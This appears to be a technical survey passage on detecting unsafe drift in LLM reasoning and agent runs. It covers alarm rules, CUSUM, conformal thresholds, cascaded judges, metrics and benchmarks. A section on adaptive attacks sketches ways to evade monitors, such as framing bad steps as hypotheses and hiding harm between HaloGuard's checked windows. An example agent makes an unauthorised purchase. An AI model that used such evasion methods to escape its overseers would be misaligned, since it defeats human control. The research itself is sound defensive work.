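When false flags cluster, more chains have none, but about half of the clusters last long enough to satisfy the two-flag rule. The rule then roughly halves the false alarms, compared with a more than eightyfold cut when the flags are independent.

In practice, a detector's scores for neighbouring tokens can be strongly correlated. Itkin (2026) measured a correlation of 0.94 in *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset*. Smoothing adds to the correlation. TrajGuard requires three consecutive flags, but its neighbouring windows share seven of their eight tokens and its running score keeps 80% of its previous value, so the three flags are much weaker evidence than three independent ones.

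Counting runs of flags in acceptable data is a safer way to choose how many consecutive flags should raise an alarm than multiplying probabilities. *Detecting Unseen Jailbreak Sources* (2026) does this for a monitor that looks for attacks from an unfamiliar source. The monitor averages the evidence over ten observations and raises an alarm after three consecutive threshold crossings, because three is the shortest run that is rare in streams from known sources.

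Requiring consecutive flags also delays the alarm. In the train example, where a flag needs a score more than 0.40 above the reference, a two-flag rule would raise the alarm at step 4 instead of step 3. A three-flag rule would raise it at step 5, when the agent buys the seat. These rules may miss short episodes altogether. If a monitor flags each unsafe step with a probability of 80%, independently, a single-flag rule catches 80% of one-step episodes, 96% of two-step episodes and 99% of three-step episodes. A two-flag rule catches 0%, 64% and 77%, respectively.

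Requiring several consecutive flagged tokens removes many false alarms and so allows a lower threshold, but lowering the threshold may not recover the time lost by waiting. *Detection Is Not Early Warning* (2026) tested rules that required 1, 16 or 64 consecutive flagged tokens, each calibrated to the same 5% false-alarm rate. The longer rules allowed lower thresholds, which flagged more tokens before the failure, but the first alarm came no earlier because the monitor had to wait for the required number of consecutive flagged tokens.

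### Adding up weak evidence

A persistence rule ignores how far each score is above or below the threshold. Moving averages and cumulative sums use that information, so they can detect a slow drift in which no single step looks alarming. In this invented series, drift begins at step 6, and the reference is again the average of 0.10 from earlier benign runs:

| Step | Score | Average of last four | Score minus 0.20 | Cumulative sum |
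|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.08 | – | −0.12 | 0.00 |
| 2 | 0.12 | – | −0.08 | 0.00 |
| 3 | 0.34 | – | 0.14 | 0.14 |
| 4 | 0.06 | 0.150 | −0.14 | 0.00 |
| 5 | 0.10 | 0.155 | −0.10 | 0.00 |
| 6 | 0.26 | 0.190 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| 7 | 0.18 | 0.150 | −0.02 | 0.04 |
| 8 | 0.32 | 0.215 | 0.12 | 0.16 |
| 9 | 0.24 | 0.250 | 0.04 | 0.20 |
| 10 | 0.28 | 0.255 | 0.08 | 0.28 |
| 11 | 0.30 | 0.285 | 0.10 | 0.38 |

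The train example's threshold of 0.50 never triggers an alarm here. Lowering it doesn't help, because step 3, which is acceptable, has the highest score in the series. Any threshold low enough to catch the drift would first raise a false alarm at that step.

The moving average spreads that isolated spike over four steps. With the alarm set to trigger above 0.22, it detects the drift at step 9. An exponential moving average, such as TrajGuard's running score, gives the most weight to recent steps and needs to store only one number. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) chose it for that reason when building a monitor for Anthropic's Claude models. Averaging the probe's scores over 16 tokens during training reduced the share of attacks that got through at a fixed refusal rate.

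A cumulative sum, often called CUSUM, adds up how far the scores exceed an allowance k:

S_t = max(0, S_(t−1) + x_t − k),

where x_t is the score at step t. A common choice for k is the midpoint between the average score in earlier benign runs and the average expected during drift. Here those are 0.10 and 0.30, so k is 0.20. The spike at step 3 raises the sum to 0.14, and step 4 brings it back to zero. From step 6 the small excesses build up, and the sum passes an alarm level of 0.25 at step 10. Because the sum can't fall below zero, a long acceptable opening doesn't build up credit that would hide later drift.

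The sum also gives an estimate of where the drift began. It was last at zero at step 5, which suggests step 6 as the onset and step 5 as a rollback target. *Detecting Fluent Optimization-Based Adversarial Prompts via Sequential Entropy Changes* (2026) describes this as the standard way to trace a change back to its start. The paper's method looks for attack strings in prompts by adding up the model's uncertainty at each token, measured relative to a baseline, with the allowance set to zero. A zero allowance would be a poor choice for long reasoning, because the sum for acceptable text wanders up and down at random and, given enough steps, will cross any fixed alarm level.

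If the distributions of scores before and after the change are known, the best increment is the logarithm of the ratio between their densities. *Unveiling the Entropy Dynamics of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) uses this version to detect when a model's reasoning passes from uncertainty to confidence. For independent scores, theory puts the lowest achievable average delay at about

ln γ / D,

where γ is the average number of steps between false alarms and D is the average evidence that each step after the change provides (the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two distributions). Going from one false alarm per 100 steps to one per 10,000 therefore only doubles the minimum delay, whereas a score with half the information doubles it at any false-alarm rate.

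Itkin's experiments on hallucinations confirm that the quality of the score matters most. The detectors read 2,700 generated texts, 943 of which contained a hallucination, with thresholds set to give one false alarm per 100 tokens on average. A linear classifier that judged each token separately took 30.8 tokens to react to the onsets it caught, while a recurrent network combined with a cumulative sum took 11.5. A better score for each token accounted for 12.9 tokens of that improvement and accumulation for 4.5, and the remaining 1.9 were within the noise. A cumulative sum based on a poor model of the score distributions took about 41 tokens, longer than the linear classifier took without accumulation.

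Those delays exclude missed onsets, and the recurrent detector caught only 24% of onsets. If each miss counts as a delay lasting to the end of the text, the detectors' average delays rise to between 56 and 66 tokens. The texts were only about 120 tokens long, so even at that level of performance the detectors raised roughly one false alarm per text.

Settings for a cumulative sum may not transfer between models either. In *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning* (2026), rules developed on GPT-4o-mini detected drift in only 6 of 18 dialogues with Llama-3 70B and 1 of 18 with Gemma 3 12B. The monitor's warm-up period also prevented any alarm before turn 40, although the first planned change came at turn 34.

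### Thresholds with statistical guarantees

Classical alarm levels for cumulative sums assume that the baseline scores follow a known or simple distribution, as *Learning to Detect Shifts in Unstructured Data Streams via Monitoring-by-Betting* (2026) points out. Conformal calibration avoids this assumption by using only the ranks of the scores. To limit false alarms to a share α of acceptable chains:

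1. Collect n acceptable chains that played no part in training the scorer.
2. Record the highest score in each chain.
3. Sort these maxima from lowest to highest.
4. Set the threshold at position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up.

With 99 chains and a limit of 5%, the threshold is the 95th smallest of the chains' maximum scores. The maximum of a new acceptable chain is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking, and only the top five lie above the threshold, so the chance of a false alarm anywhere in the chain is at most 5%. Correlation between steps within a chain doesn't affect this bound, because each chain contributes a single number. The procedure works equally well with the highest moving average or cumulative sum in each chain.

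Another option is to divide the allowed false-alarm rate among the steps, which is called a Bonferroni correction. *Valid Early Detection of Memorization in Diffusion Models* (2026), a paper on monitoring image generators, proves that both this correction and calibrating on the maximum score keep the overall false-alarm rate within the limit. But dividing 5% among 40 steps leaves 0.125% for each, and a conformal threshold that strict needs at least 799 calibration chains, compared with at least 19 when calibrating on the maximum.

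*Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues, 2026) applied a single calibrated threshold to mathematical reasoning and to harmful conversations, and false alarms stayed within the chosen limit in both. How much the monitor caught depended on the scorer. A verifier trained on the same dataset let it flag nearly all unsafe replies, whereas Llama Guard, a general guard model, let it flag fewer than 80% of unsafe conversations. When the researchers replaced a process reward model with the generating model's own token probabilities, the share of wrong solutions caught at a 30% false-alarm rate fell from over 90% to around 50%. Limiting false alarms doesn't ensure that a monitor catches anything, since a monitor that never raises an alarm also stays within the limit.

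The same method can limit missed errors. CROP, the procedure in Cheung, Veeraraghavan and colleagues' *Conformal Certification of Reasoning Trace Prefixes* (2026), keeps the steps of a finished chain that come before the first one whose score exceeds a threshold. It chooses the threshold so that at most a share α of chains have a labelled error in the part it keeps. A raw score that is normal for one kind of task can be alarming for another. In one arithmetic example, a correct step had an error score of 0.959, but CROP kept it because the calibrated threshold was 0.995. On a set of word problems, the threshold was 0.156, so CROP cut a chain before a faulty step that scored 0.473.

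#### Tests that remain valid after every step

A sequential test keeps a running total of evidence that a monitor may check as often as it likes. One such total is the ratio

M_t = p_bad(s₁, …, s_t) / p_good(s₁, …, s_t),

which compares how probable the scores so far are in bad chains and in good ones. In a good chain its average is 1 at every step, like the wealth of a gambler who starts with one dollar and bets at fair odds. By Ville's inequality, the chance that it ever reaches 1/α is at most α, so a 5% limit means an alarm at 20.

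Suppose a scorer flags 40% of steps in bad chains and 10% in good ones, and the flags are independent. Each flag multiplies the likelihood ratio by 4, and each unflagged step multiplies it by 0.6/0.9, or two thirds. For the sequence flag, flag, no flag, flag, the ratio is 4, 16, 10.7 and then 42.7, and the monitor raises an alarm at the fourth step. This version suits chains that are bad throughout. If a chain starts with 20 unflagged steps, the ratio falls to 0.0003, and it then takes nine flags in a row to raise an alarm instead of three. A cumulative sum of the log ratios avoids this by resetting to zero whenever it would fall below zero.

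*E-valuator* (Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues, 2025) estimates the ratio from all the scores so far, using a separate classifier for each step. This removes the need for independence, and the classifiers can learn that bad chains often begin well if the training data include such chains. However, an estimated ratio does not satisfy Ville's inequality exactly. On a question-answering dataset with a false-alarm limit of 40%, an alarm level based on the inequality gave 41% false alarms. E-valuator therefore sets its alarm level from the highest ratios in successful calibration chains. With the paper's settings, an overall limit of 5% requires at least 116 such chains, and 1% requires at least 765. With fewer, the alarm level is infinite and the monitor never raises an alarm.

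On that dataset, E-valuator caught 78% of failing chains, while a single threshold calibrated by the same procedure caught 36%. Part of the gap arose because the single threshold used less of its false-alarm allowance, flagging 12% of successful chains while E-valuator flagged 31%. Either rate would be hard to tolerate in deployment, so the comparison is little guide to performance at a 1% false-alarm rate.

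The two studies disagree about whether E-valuator raises alarms sooner than a single threshold. Sadhuka and colleagues found that it stopped failing chains sooner, while Schirmer and colleagues found that it caught more wrong solutions in mathematics, but later. Schirmer and colleagues average the delay only over the unsafe chains that a monitor catches, so a monitor that also catches difficult cases near the end looks slower. Sadhuka and colleagues appear to average over all failing chains, which favors a monitor that catches more of them.

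#### When the guarantees hold

Conformal guarantees require the calibration chains and future chains to be exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of them is equally likely. This holds if they are independent samples from the same mix of tasks, produced by the same model with the same prompting, and labelled by the same rules. The scorer must also stay fixed during calibration. *Learn then Bet* (2026) relaxes this last condition with bounds on false alarms and misses that hold even when the same agent runs are used for both learning and calibration.

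Longer chains can break the guarantee even if each step resembles those in the calibration chains, because a chain's highest score tends to rise with the number of steps. Restarting after an alarm can also break it, because the resumed chain contains edits or reminders that the calibration chains lacked. *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) recommends suspending the old guarantees and recalibrating once a monitor detects a shift.

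A limit on false alarms depends only on acceptable chains, so it still holds when a new kind of attack appears. Limiting missed drift requires unsafe calibration chains that resemble future unsafe chains, but attackers have a strong incentive to make theirs different.

The guarantee also holds only on average, so a monitor with a 5% limit on false alarms may raise them on 1% of travel questions and 30% of medical ones. The risk per task also depends on whether the limit applies to actions or whole tasks. *CORA* (2026), which monitors agents that operate phones, limits the expected share of actions that are harmful and executed. At a 1% limit, 40-action tasks could average 0.4 such actions each. If no task contained more than one, 40% of tasks would involve harm. *G-CARB* (2026) avoids this by setting the limit per task.

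### Letting a cheap score call an expensive judge

A two-stage monitor runs a lightweight scorer all the time and a more compute-intensive judge only when the score is high. Because the judge must confirm each alarm, the scorer's threshold can be much lower than if it raised alarms alone. If the scorer sends a share r₁ of unsafe chains and f₁ of acceptable chains to the judge, and the judge flags shares r₂ and f₂ of those, the monitor catches r₁ × r₂ of unsafe chains and wrongly stops f₁ × f₂ of acceptable ones.

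Here are three invented thresholds with a judge that flags 90% of the unsafe chains it receives and 5% of the acceptable ones:

| First threshold | Unsafe chains sent (%) | Acceptable chains sent (%) | Unsafe chains caught (%) | Acceptable chains stopped (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 70 | 1 | 63 | 0.05 |
| Low | 95 | 10 | 85.5 | 0.5 |
| None, send everything | 100 | 100 | 90 | 5 |

Moving from the high threshold to the low one catches 22.5 percentage points more of the unsafe chains. Sending everything to the judge adds only 4.5 points and makes false alarms ten times as common. No threshold can bring detection above the judge's own 90%. If the judge cannot detect a type of attack, as with the ciphers that TrajGuard's default judge missed, lowering the first threshold won't help.

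Cunningham and colleagues' final system follows this pattern. On real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, a probe sent about 5.5% of exchanges to a second classifier, and the system refused 0.05% of all exchanges, or fewer than one in a hundred of those escalated. The final score weights the probe at 55% and the classifier at 45%. The classifier's errors overlapped less with the probe's than with another classifier's. People paid to break the system found one serious vulnerability in about 198,000 attempts.

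A monitor can also use two thresholds and consult the judge only for scores between them. *StepShield* (2026) first checks steps against fixed text patterns, which settled 74.2% of agents' steps without a judge and cut costs by about the same proportion. Kramár and colleagues found that consulting a language model on about 8% of prompts gave a lower error than using either the probe or the language model alone. Past the optimum, consulting it more often increased the error because it began to overrule the probe's correct decisions. The error bars were wide, so the exact optimum is uncertain.

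Choosing the cases in which the probe is least certain, as *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025) did, ignores whether the judge would do any better. Pona, Kazemi and colleagues (2026), in *Calibrate-Then-Delegate*, train a second probe to predict the benefit of a judge's opinion:

benefit = P_judge(correct label) − P_probe(correct label).

The task was to recognise high-stakes conversations. In one, a user asked how to damage someone's car, and the safety probe gave the wrong verdict with high confidence. An uncertainty-based rule would not have called the judge, but the benefit probe did. In another, about an ordinary wrist scan, the safety probe was right and the judge gave the wrong answer with near-certainty, so the benefit probe kept the original verdict. With judge calls limited to 35% of inputs, the method improved accuracy by 2.8 points over uncertainty-based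 selection. It guarantees with 90% confidence that the rate of judge calls stays within the limit, provided that future inputs come from the same distribution. The method can guarantee a target accuracy instead, but it returns no threshold if none achieves the target.

These experiments used single inputs. During a long chain, the first stage may call the judge several times, and the judge's errors also accumulate. If each call has an independent 5% chance of wrongly flagging an acceptable chain, five calls give a 23% chance of stopping it. Resetting the score after a safe verdict, as TrajGuard does, reduces the number of calls.

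The best way to choose the first threshold is therefore to run both stages on complete labelled chains with each candidate threshold, recording how many judge calls each chain needs, whether the system ever stops it, and whether it stops unsafe chains before the harm occurs. Among the thresholds that stay within the limits on false alarms and computation, the best choice is the one that stops the most unsafe chains in time. Its false-alarm rate then needs to be checked on new chains, because a threshold picked as the best of many usually performs worse on new chains than on those used to pick it.

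## Measuring false alarms and missed drift

In the train example, a monitor with the higher threshold of 0.60 raises its alarm at step 4. The drift began at step 3, when the agent went looking for a payment card, and the purchase came at step 5. The alarm counts as a success if the measure is whether the monitor caught the drift before the harm, and as a failure if the measure is whether it found the first unsafe step. Published results use several such measures:

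| Measure | Definition | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| False-positive rate per step | Share of acceptable steps flagged | How noisy is the scorer? |
| False-positive rate per chain | Share of acceptable chains with at least one alarm | How often does the monitor interrupt good work? |
| Miss rate | Share of drifting chains with no alarm, or none in time | How much drift gets through? |
| First-step localisation | Share of drifting chains where the alarm falls exactly on the onset | Can a controller use the alarm to choose a rollback point? |
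| Detection delay | Steps or tokens from the onset to the alarm | How far does the drift go first? |
| AUROC | Probability that a random unsafe item scores above a random safe one | How well do the scores separate the two groups across all thresholds? |
| Attack success rate | Share of adversarial prompts that still produce the unsafe result | How much can an attacker still achieve? |
| Accuracy lost | Drop in accuracy on ordinary tasks with the monitor running | What do honest users give up? |

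*AutoMonitor-Bench* (2026) reports miss rates and false-alarm rates separately for a range of language-model monitors, and both vary widely from model to model. A single combined score would not show whether a monitor misses too much or raises too many false alarms.

Localisation is a stricter test than detection. Wang and colleagues report that the monitor flagged exactly the annotated step in 92% of faulty chains. A flag one step late counts as a failure, even if it would have stopped the chain in time. The share of faulty chains flagged at any step is therefore at least 92%.

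A detection rate can also mislead when it is reported without the delay. *Run One, Get Two* (2026) describes ToRA, a streaming safety check for locally run models. With false alarms held to 5%, ToRA caught 83.6% of unsafe replies, with a median delay of 5 tokens. A pilot version trained without labels marking where the unsafe content began caught slightly more, 85.0%, but its median delay was 25 tokens.

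An alarm can also come too early. For *NExT-Guard* (2026), people marked where unsafe content began in 300 replies, and two streaming guards tended to intervene before that point. A test that accepts any alarm on an unsafe reply would count these early alarms as hits. They might be good forecasts, or false alarms on replies that happened to become unsafe later. Telling the two apart requires running the guard on replies that open the same way but stay safe.

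A monitor's AUROC can differ depending on whether it is calculated for whole replies or individual tokens. The *SingProbe Technical Report* (2026) calculates both, using each reply's highest score for the whole-reply figure. Among the five hidden-state monitors that the SingProbe team trained, the one using the Kelp method was the best at recognising bad replies, with an average AUROC of 0.991, but the worst at showing where they went bad, with an average token AUROC of 0.919.

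A low attack success rate may only mean that the monitor stops many reasoning chains. In Wang and colleagues' tests, PIGuard located the first faulty step in fewer than 5% of chains, yet it cut the success rate of the BadChain attack on DeepSeek-V3.2 from 89.0% to 31.5%. It also flagged 33.7% of the correct solutions in ProcessBench, and GPT-4o's accuracy on the MMLU knowledge test fell from 82.3% to 55.0% with PIGuard running. Much of the apparent protection probably came from stopping chains indiscriminately.

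### How researchers establish the correct onset

Localisation and delay have to be measured against a correct onset. Human annotators usually decide where that is, but they agree less as the judgement gets harder. The three students who marked faulty steps for Wang and colleagues reached an agreement of 0.89 (Fleiss' kappa). In *HarmThoughts* (Kakkar, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), annotators assigned each sentence of a jailbroken reasoning trace to one of 16 behaviours, such as talking oneself out of a refusal. Agreement was 0.74 in one group and 0.80 in the other. For *PreAct-Bench* (2026), annotators read a plan that stopped just before its first openly unethical action and judged whether such an action would follow. Their agreement averaged only 0.46, on a slightly different statistic.

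Human labelling is slow, so researchers often use a language model to label more data. In HarmThoughts, people labelled 691 sentences from 13 traces, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 then labelled the full set of 56,931 sentences for about $22. Kakkar and colleagues checked the model's labels by comparing how often each label occurred in the human and model labels. The proportions were close, but that comparison would not reveal individual sentences with the wrong label.

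The model that labelled the sentences could also see the whole trace. It would label a remark that an activity is illegal as acknowledging risk if a refusal follows, but as a hollow disclaimer if the monitored model goes on to comply. A live monitor has to judge the remark before either happens, so it cannot reliably predict some of these labels. SingStreamBench, the SingProbe team's benchmark, avoids this problem. The language model Kimi-K2.6 reads the first sentence of a reply, then the first two, and so on, and the onset is the sentence that first makes the text so far unsafe.

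Another method infers a step's label from sampled continuations. A model finishes the solution several times from that step, and the step counts as correct if at least one attempt reaches the right answer. *An Efficient and Precise Training Data Construction Framework for Process-supervised Reward Model* (2025) points out that the model may repair an earlier mistake, so the faulty step gets a "correct" label. Similarly, an unsafe step could get a "safe" label if the model recovers from it and refuses.

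The best labelling method can depend on the task. *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) compares reward models trained on human labels, a model judge's labels and sampled continuations. Human labels gave the best results at finding the first error, with less than a third as much data, and sampled continuations gave the worst. At picking the best of eight solutions, sampled continuations came first and human labels last. This is likely because sampled continuations estimate the chance of a correct final answer, which matters when picking a solution, whereas a monitor has to find the error itself.

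Researchers can also construct text with a known onset. *HaloGuard 2.0* trains on replies whose safe opening and harmful continuation were generated separately, so the boundary between them is known exactly. However, a guard might learn to recognise the join rather than the harm.

For the train example, three reasonable rules give three onsets, and the same alarm at step 4 gets three different scores:

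| Labelling rule | Onset | Alarm at step 4 |
|---|---|---|
| First step that serves a goal the traveller did not set | Step 3 | One step late |
| First step from which most sampled continuations end in a purchase (assumed to be step 4) | Step 4 | Exact |
| First unauthorised purchase | Step 5 | One step early |

### ProcessBench and DeltaBench

Work on monitors often uses two benchmarks of faulty reasoning steps. One is *ProcessBench* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), which contains 3,400 solutions to mathematics problems, from grade-school to Olympiad level, written by twelve open models. A detector has to name the earliest faulty step or report that there is none. Three experts with doctoral-level training labelled each solution, using the reference answer. If they disagreed, the team added up to two more experts until three agreed.

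The team discarded about 30% of solutions, nearly all because no three experts agreed. Even in the hardest subset, the first three experts had agreed on only 47.8% of the faulty Olympiad-level solutions that were kept. The benchmark therefore leaves out many of the cases where the error's location is most debatable.

Its main score is the harmonic mean of two accuracies:

F1 = 2ab / (a + b),

where a is the share of faulty solutions in which the detector finds the exact first error, and b is the share of correct solutions that it passes. This differs from the F1 used for guard models. A detector that flags nothing scores zero, because a is zero. But a detector with a = 60% and b = 90% scores 72%, and so does one with the two figures swapped, although the second wrongly flags four times as many correct solutions.

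In the original tests, OpenAI's o1-mini scored 87.9% and GPT-4o scored 61.9%. A process reward model trained on human labels scored 56.5%, and one trained on sampled continuations scored 31.5%. Those models are old, but *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026) still uses the benchmark and also reports a very low score for a reward model trained on automatically generated labels.

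ProcessBench also shows why a correct final answer can't serve as a label for the steps. Among solutions with the right answer, 3.5% of those to grade-school problems contained a faulty step, compared with 51.8% in the hardest subset.

ProcessBench solutions average between five and nine steps, which is short for a reasoning model. *Can Large Language Models Detect Errors in Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning?* (He, Li and colleagues, 2025) introduces DeltaBench, a set of 1,236 longer chains on mathematics, programming, science and general reasoning, averaging about 4,400 tokens. Each chain is divided into sections, about 16 on average, and people marked every section that contained an error. A detector therefore has to find later errors as well as the first.

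The best detector in 2025, GPT-4-turbo, found 57.2% of the faulty sections, and only 37.4% of the sections it flagged were faulty. Its F1 was 40.8%. Prompted models did worse on longer chains, while process reward models were steadier but scored lower overall. DeepSeek-R1 did 36% worse at criticising its own chains than those of other models, which is a reason not to make a model the only monitor of its own reasoning. Newer models are likely to score much higher, so these figures are better evidence of the task's difficulty than of how well current monitors perform.

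Neither benchmark tests detection of unsafe drift, because both collect unintentional mistakes and include no harmful requests, unauthorised goals or attackers. They therefore do not test whether a detector can catch harmful reasoning that contains no errors, and they provide little information about false alarms on sensitive but acceptable reasoning. DeltaBench also cannot give a realistic false-alarm rate for ordinary work, because He and colleagues selected chains that were likely to contain errors.

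SingStreamBench includes harmful requests that the model refuses, safe openings that continue safely, and safe openings that lead into harmful content. A guard that reacts to the request or the opening will raise false alarms on the first two kinds.

A guard can learn to judge mainly the prompt, as an early version of HaloGuard 2.0 did. Its average F1 was 72.8% on six ordinary benchmarks, but it correctly judged only 13.9% of pairs made up of a safe and an unsafe reply to the same prompt. A long chain of thought about a suspicious request would presumably expose this weakness at every step.

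### How many alarms are right

Benchmarks contain much more unsafe material than ordinary traffic. In the six benchmarks used for HaloGuard 2.0, between 16.7% and 57.4% of replies are unsafe. When drift is rare, even a small false-positive rate can produce more false alarms than true ones.

Suppose a service handles 100,000 chains a day and 0.5% of them drift. That makes 500 drifting chains and 99,500 acceptable ones. A monitor that catches 92% of the drifting chains and wrongly flags 2% of the others raises 460 true alarms and 1,990 false ones, so about 19% of its alarms are right. The general formula for this share, called precision, is

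precision = pr / [pr + (1 − p)f],

where p is the share of chains that drift, r the share of those that the monitor catches, and f the false-positive rate per chain. Changing only f gives:

| False-positive rate (%) | True alarms | False alarms | Alarms that are right (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.75 | 460 | 5,721 | 7 |
| 2 | 460 | 1,990 | 19 |
| 0.46 | 460 | 458 | 50 |
| 0.1 | 460 | about 100 | 82 |

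These rates are illustrative. The 92%, 5.75% and roughly 2% figures come from Wang and colleagues' tests on reasoning errors, not harmful drift. The 0.5% is invented, and the true rate for any particular service may be far higher or lower. If half the chains drifted, as in a balanced benchmark, and the same monitor had a 2% false-positive rate, 98% of its alarms would be correct.

Whether 19% is acceptable depends on what happens after an alarm. At five minutes each, 2,450 alarms would take about 204 hours of human review a day, or full-time work for around 26 people. Automatically ending the task after each alarm would stop 1,990 acceptable chains. Inserting a short safety reminder would be much less disruptive.

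Even a mild intervention can do net harm if too many alarms are wrong. *Language Models Steer on Injected Uncertainty Tokens, but Fail to Self-Monitor* (2026) tests what happens when a monitor inserts a tag expressing uncertainty into a model's reasoning. If the tag raises accuracy by G after a faulty step and lowers it by L after a sound one, it helps on average only when the monitor's precision exceeds L / (L + G). For Llama-3.1-8B, L was 13.0 points with one prompt and 22.8 with another, and the break-even precision was 56.0% and 58.9% respectively. A mathematics monitor might reach that precision because faulty steps are more common than unsafe drift. The monitor in the example, with a precision of 19%, would be far below it.

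### Monitoring Monitorability

Error rates describe a monitor and a monitored model together. A miss can occur because the monitor is weak or because the chain of thought doesn't contain the relevant information. Guan and colleagues (2025), in *Monitoring Monitorability*, study how much a monitor can learn from a model's reasoning. This is the full account of OpenAI's 13 evaluations, which fall into three kinds:

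- Intervention tests change something in the prompt, such as adding a hint to an answer. The monitor has to tell from the reasoning whether the change influenced the model.
- Process tests use problems that can be solved in only a few ways, and the monitor has to identify the way the model took.
- Outcome-property tests check whether the monitor can tell if the result has a particular property, for example that the model cheated on the task.

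The combined measure multiplies the share of true cases that the monitor flags by the share of negative cases that it leaves alone:

score = true-positive rate × true-negative rate.

A monitor that catches 92% of true cases and wrongly flags 2% of the others scores 0.92 × 0.98 = 0.90. One that flags everything, or nothing, scores zero, and one that flips a coin scores 0.25. Like the F1 in ProcessBench, the product gives equal weight to catching true cases and avoiding false alarms, and does not account for how rare true cases are in practice. A monitor that scores 0.90 can therefore still have the 19% precision calculated above.

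Intervention tests have to estimate what share of answers were due to the hint, because nobody can tell whether a particular answer was. *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability* (2026) sets out the calculation. Suppose a model gives the hinted answer 60% of the time with the hint and 20% without it. The hint then accounts for 40 of every 60 hinted answers, or two thirds, and a useful monitor should flag at least that share. A monitor that flags half of the hinted answers gets a true-positive rate of 0.50 / 0.67 = 0.75. The rate is capped at 1, so a monitor that flags every hinted answer is not penalized for flagging the third that would have occurred anyway.

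Some later studies keep only part of the measure. *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models* (2026) uses a score with the same adjustment for hits but no term for false alarms, so a monitor that flags everything would score 1. *Controllable Chains of Thought Can Reveal Less, Even Without Evasion Training* (2026) uses the full product. It sets the threshold for 5% false positives on one set of runs and measures the true-negative rate on held-out runs.

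Guan and colleagues found that most of the leading models they tested were fairly, but not perfectly, monitorable. Longer reasoning was generally easier to monitor. Further reinforcement learning did not materially reduce monitorability at the scale of training they studied. A smaller model reasoning at greater length could match a larger model's ability and be easier to monitor, though it used more compute in total. Giving a weak monitor more compute helped, especially if it could read the chain of thought. Asking the model follow-up questions and showing the monitor the model's reasoning behind its answers also helped.

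These findings concern models from 2025, and the reinforcement learning result in particular may not hold for larger-scale training. The tests provide good evidence that written reasoning carries useful information, but because they score complete chains, they do not measure whether a live monitor would raise an alarm at the right step.

### Recurring faults in published tests

Benign tests are often too easy. The SingProbe team measured false alarms on mathematics, programming, science questions and general instructions. Their larger monitor flagged 0.01% of replies, but Llama-Guard-3-8B, an older guard, flagged only 0.07%. The same guard raised an alarm on 59.4% of the safe cases in StreamSafe, the benchmark of reasoning and answers used for SentGuard. Repeated checks on StreamSafe explain part of that difference, since the SingProbe team ran the guard only once, on the finished reply.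 False alarm rates also depend on the test material. With the same decision rule, HaloGuard 2.0 wrongly flagged 4.9% of safe replies in one benchmark and 27.0% in another.

Lowering the false-positive rate on easy text can also reduce detection. The HaloGuard team relabelled about 19,000 borderline replies as safe and trained the guard on them without adding matching unsafe replies. False positives halved, but the share of unsafe replies the guard caught fell by 17 points because it had begun to treat whole topics as safe.

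Benchmark labels are another source of error. The HaloGuard team reviewed 3,107 apparent mistakes by an intermediate version of its guard and attributed 19.4% to wrong labels and 18.1% to differences in policy, with some overlap. The reviewers were judging their own product by their own rules, which may have inflated both figures. Even so, a difference of one or two points between guards may reflect how closely each guard's definition of "unsafe" matches the benchmark's.

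This problem is worse when the judge is related to the monitor. *Run One, Get Two* warns about this overlap in SingStreamBench, whose onset labels came from Kimi-K2.6, one of the models that labelled SingProbe's training data. A monitor can score well on such a test by reproducing the judge's habits, including its mistakes. Wu and colleagues reduce the dependence on any one model by taking a majority vote of three models and sending cases without verifiable evidence to people. The three models may still share a bias.

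Many test sets are too small to establish the low false-alarm rates that matter. If a monitor raises no false alarms on n acceptable chains, the 95% upper confidence bound on its true false-alarm rate is about 3/n. Zero in 100 is therefore compatible with a rate of 3%, or nearly 3,000 false alarms a day in the service described above. At a rate of 0.46%, half the alarms would be right. Supporting a rate below that requires a test with about 650 acceptable chains and no false alarms. The manually verified version of SingStreamBench has 210 samples in six categories, an average of 35 each. Zero false alarms in 35 would still be compatible with rates of up to about 8%.

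Choosing the threshold on the test data also inflates a monitor's score. For HaloGuard 2.0, the effect was only 0.3 points of F1 when the same rule was used for all six benchmarks, but choosing a separate threshold for each would have added about three points. Someone deploying the guard would not know which benchmark the next request resembles, and so would not know which threshold to use.

Many tests leave out detection delay, and those that include it often omit missed drift. For an agent, the delay in tokens matters less than whether the alarm came before a harmful action.

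Few tests are adaptive, meaning that the attacker knows about the monitor and tries to defeat it. Wang and colleagues attack the reasoning model and assume the attacker has no access to the monitor. An attacker who knew the monitor's instructions might phrase each bad step as a hypothesis, because the monitor is told to let speculation pass. HaloGuard 2.0 checks long replies in two windows, one at the start and one at the end, which together cover roughly 4,000 tokens. An attacker who knew this could place the harmful part in the middle of a 10,000-token chain. The attempts by paid testers to break Anthropic's classifiers are stronger evidence, because the testers could change their approach after each failure.

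### What an auditor should ask for

An auditor needs at least the following, for the exact versions of the model and monitor in use:

1. The definition of unsafe drift, the rule for locating its onset, who or what applied the rule, how well the labellers agreed, and how many cases the researchers discarded.
2. The threshold and alarm rule, with confirmation that the developer fixed both before seeing the test data.
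3. False alarms per chain, as counts as well as percentages, with separate results for ordinary work, safe work on sensitive subjects, and chains as long as those in deployment.
4. Misses for each kind of drift, including unassigned work, and the share of drifting chains flagged before any harm.
5. The distribution of delays, with early alarms shown separately and missed chains included.
6. The expected number of alarms per day, and the share that would be right, at several plausible rates of drift.
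7. Attack success and ordinary task accuracy with and without the monitor, with halted tasks counted separately from correct answers.
8. The results of adaptive attacks, including what the attackers knew and how many attempts they made.

The auditor also needs evidence that the written reasoning is worth monitoring, because a better threshold won't help if the model has stopped writing down the reasoning that matters. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) describes monitoring as a chain of five conditions, with an indicator for developers to disclose for each. Two of the conditions are that the model must need written reasoning for complex tasks and that the monitor must catch harm. If several indicators deteriorate at once, the earliest failed condition in the chain shows where monitoring first broke down.

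## Stopping, pruning or rewriting a flagged step

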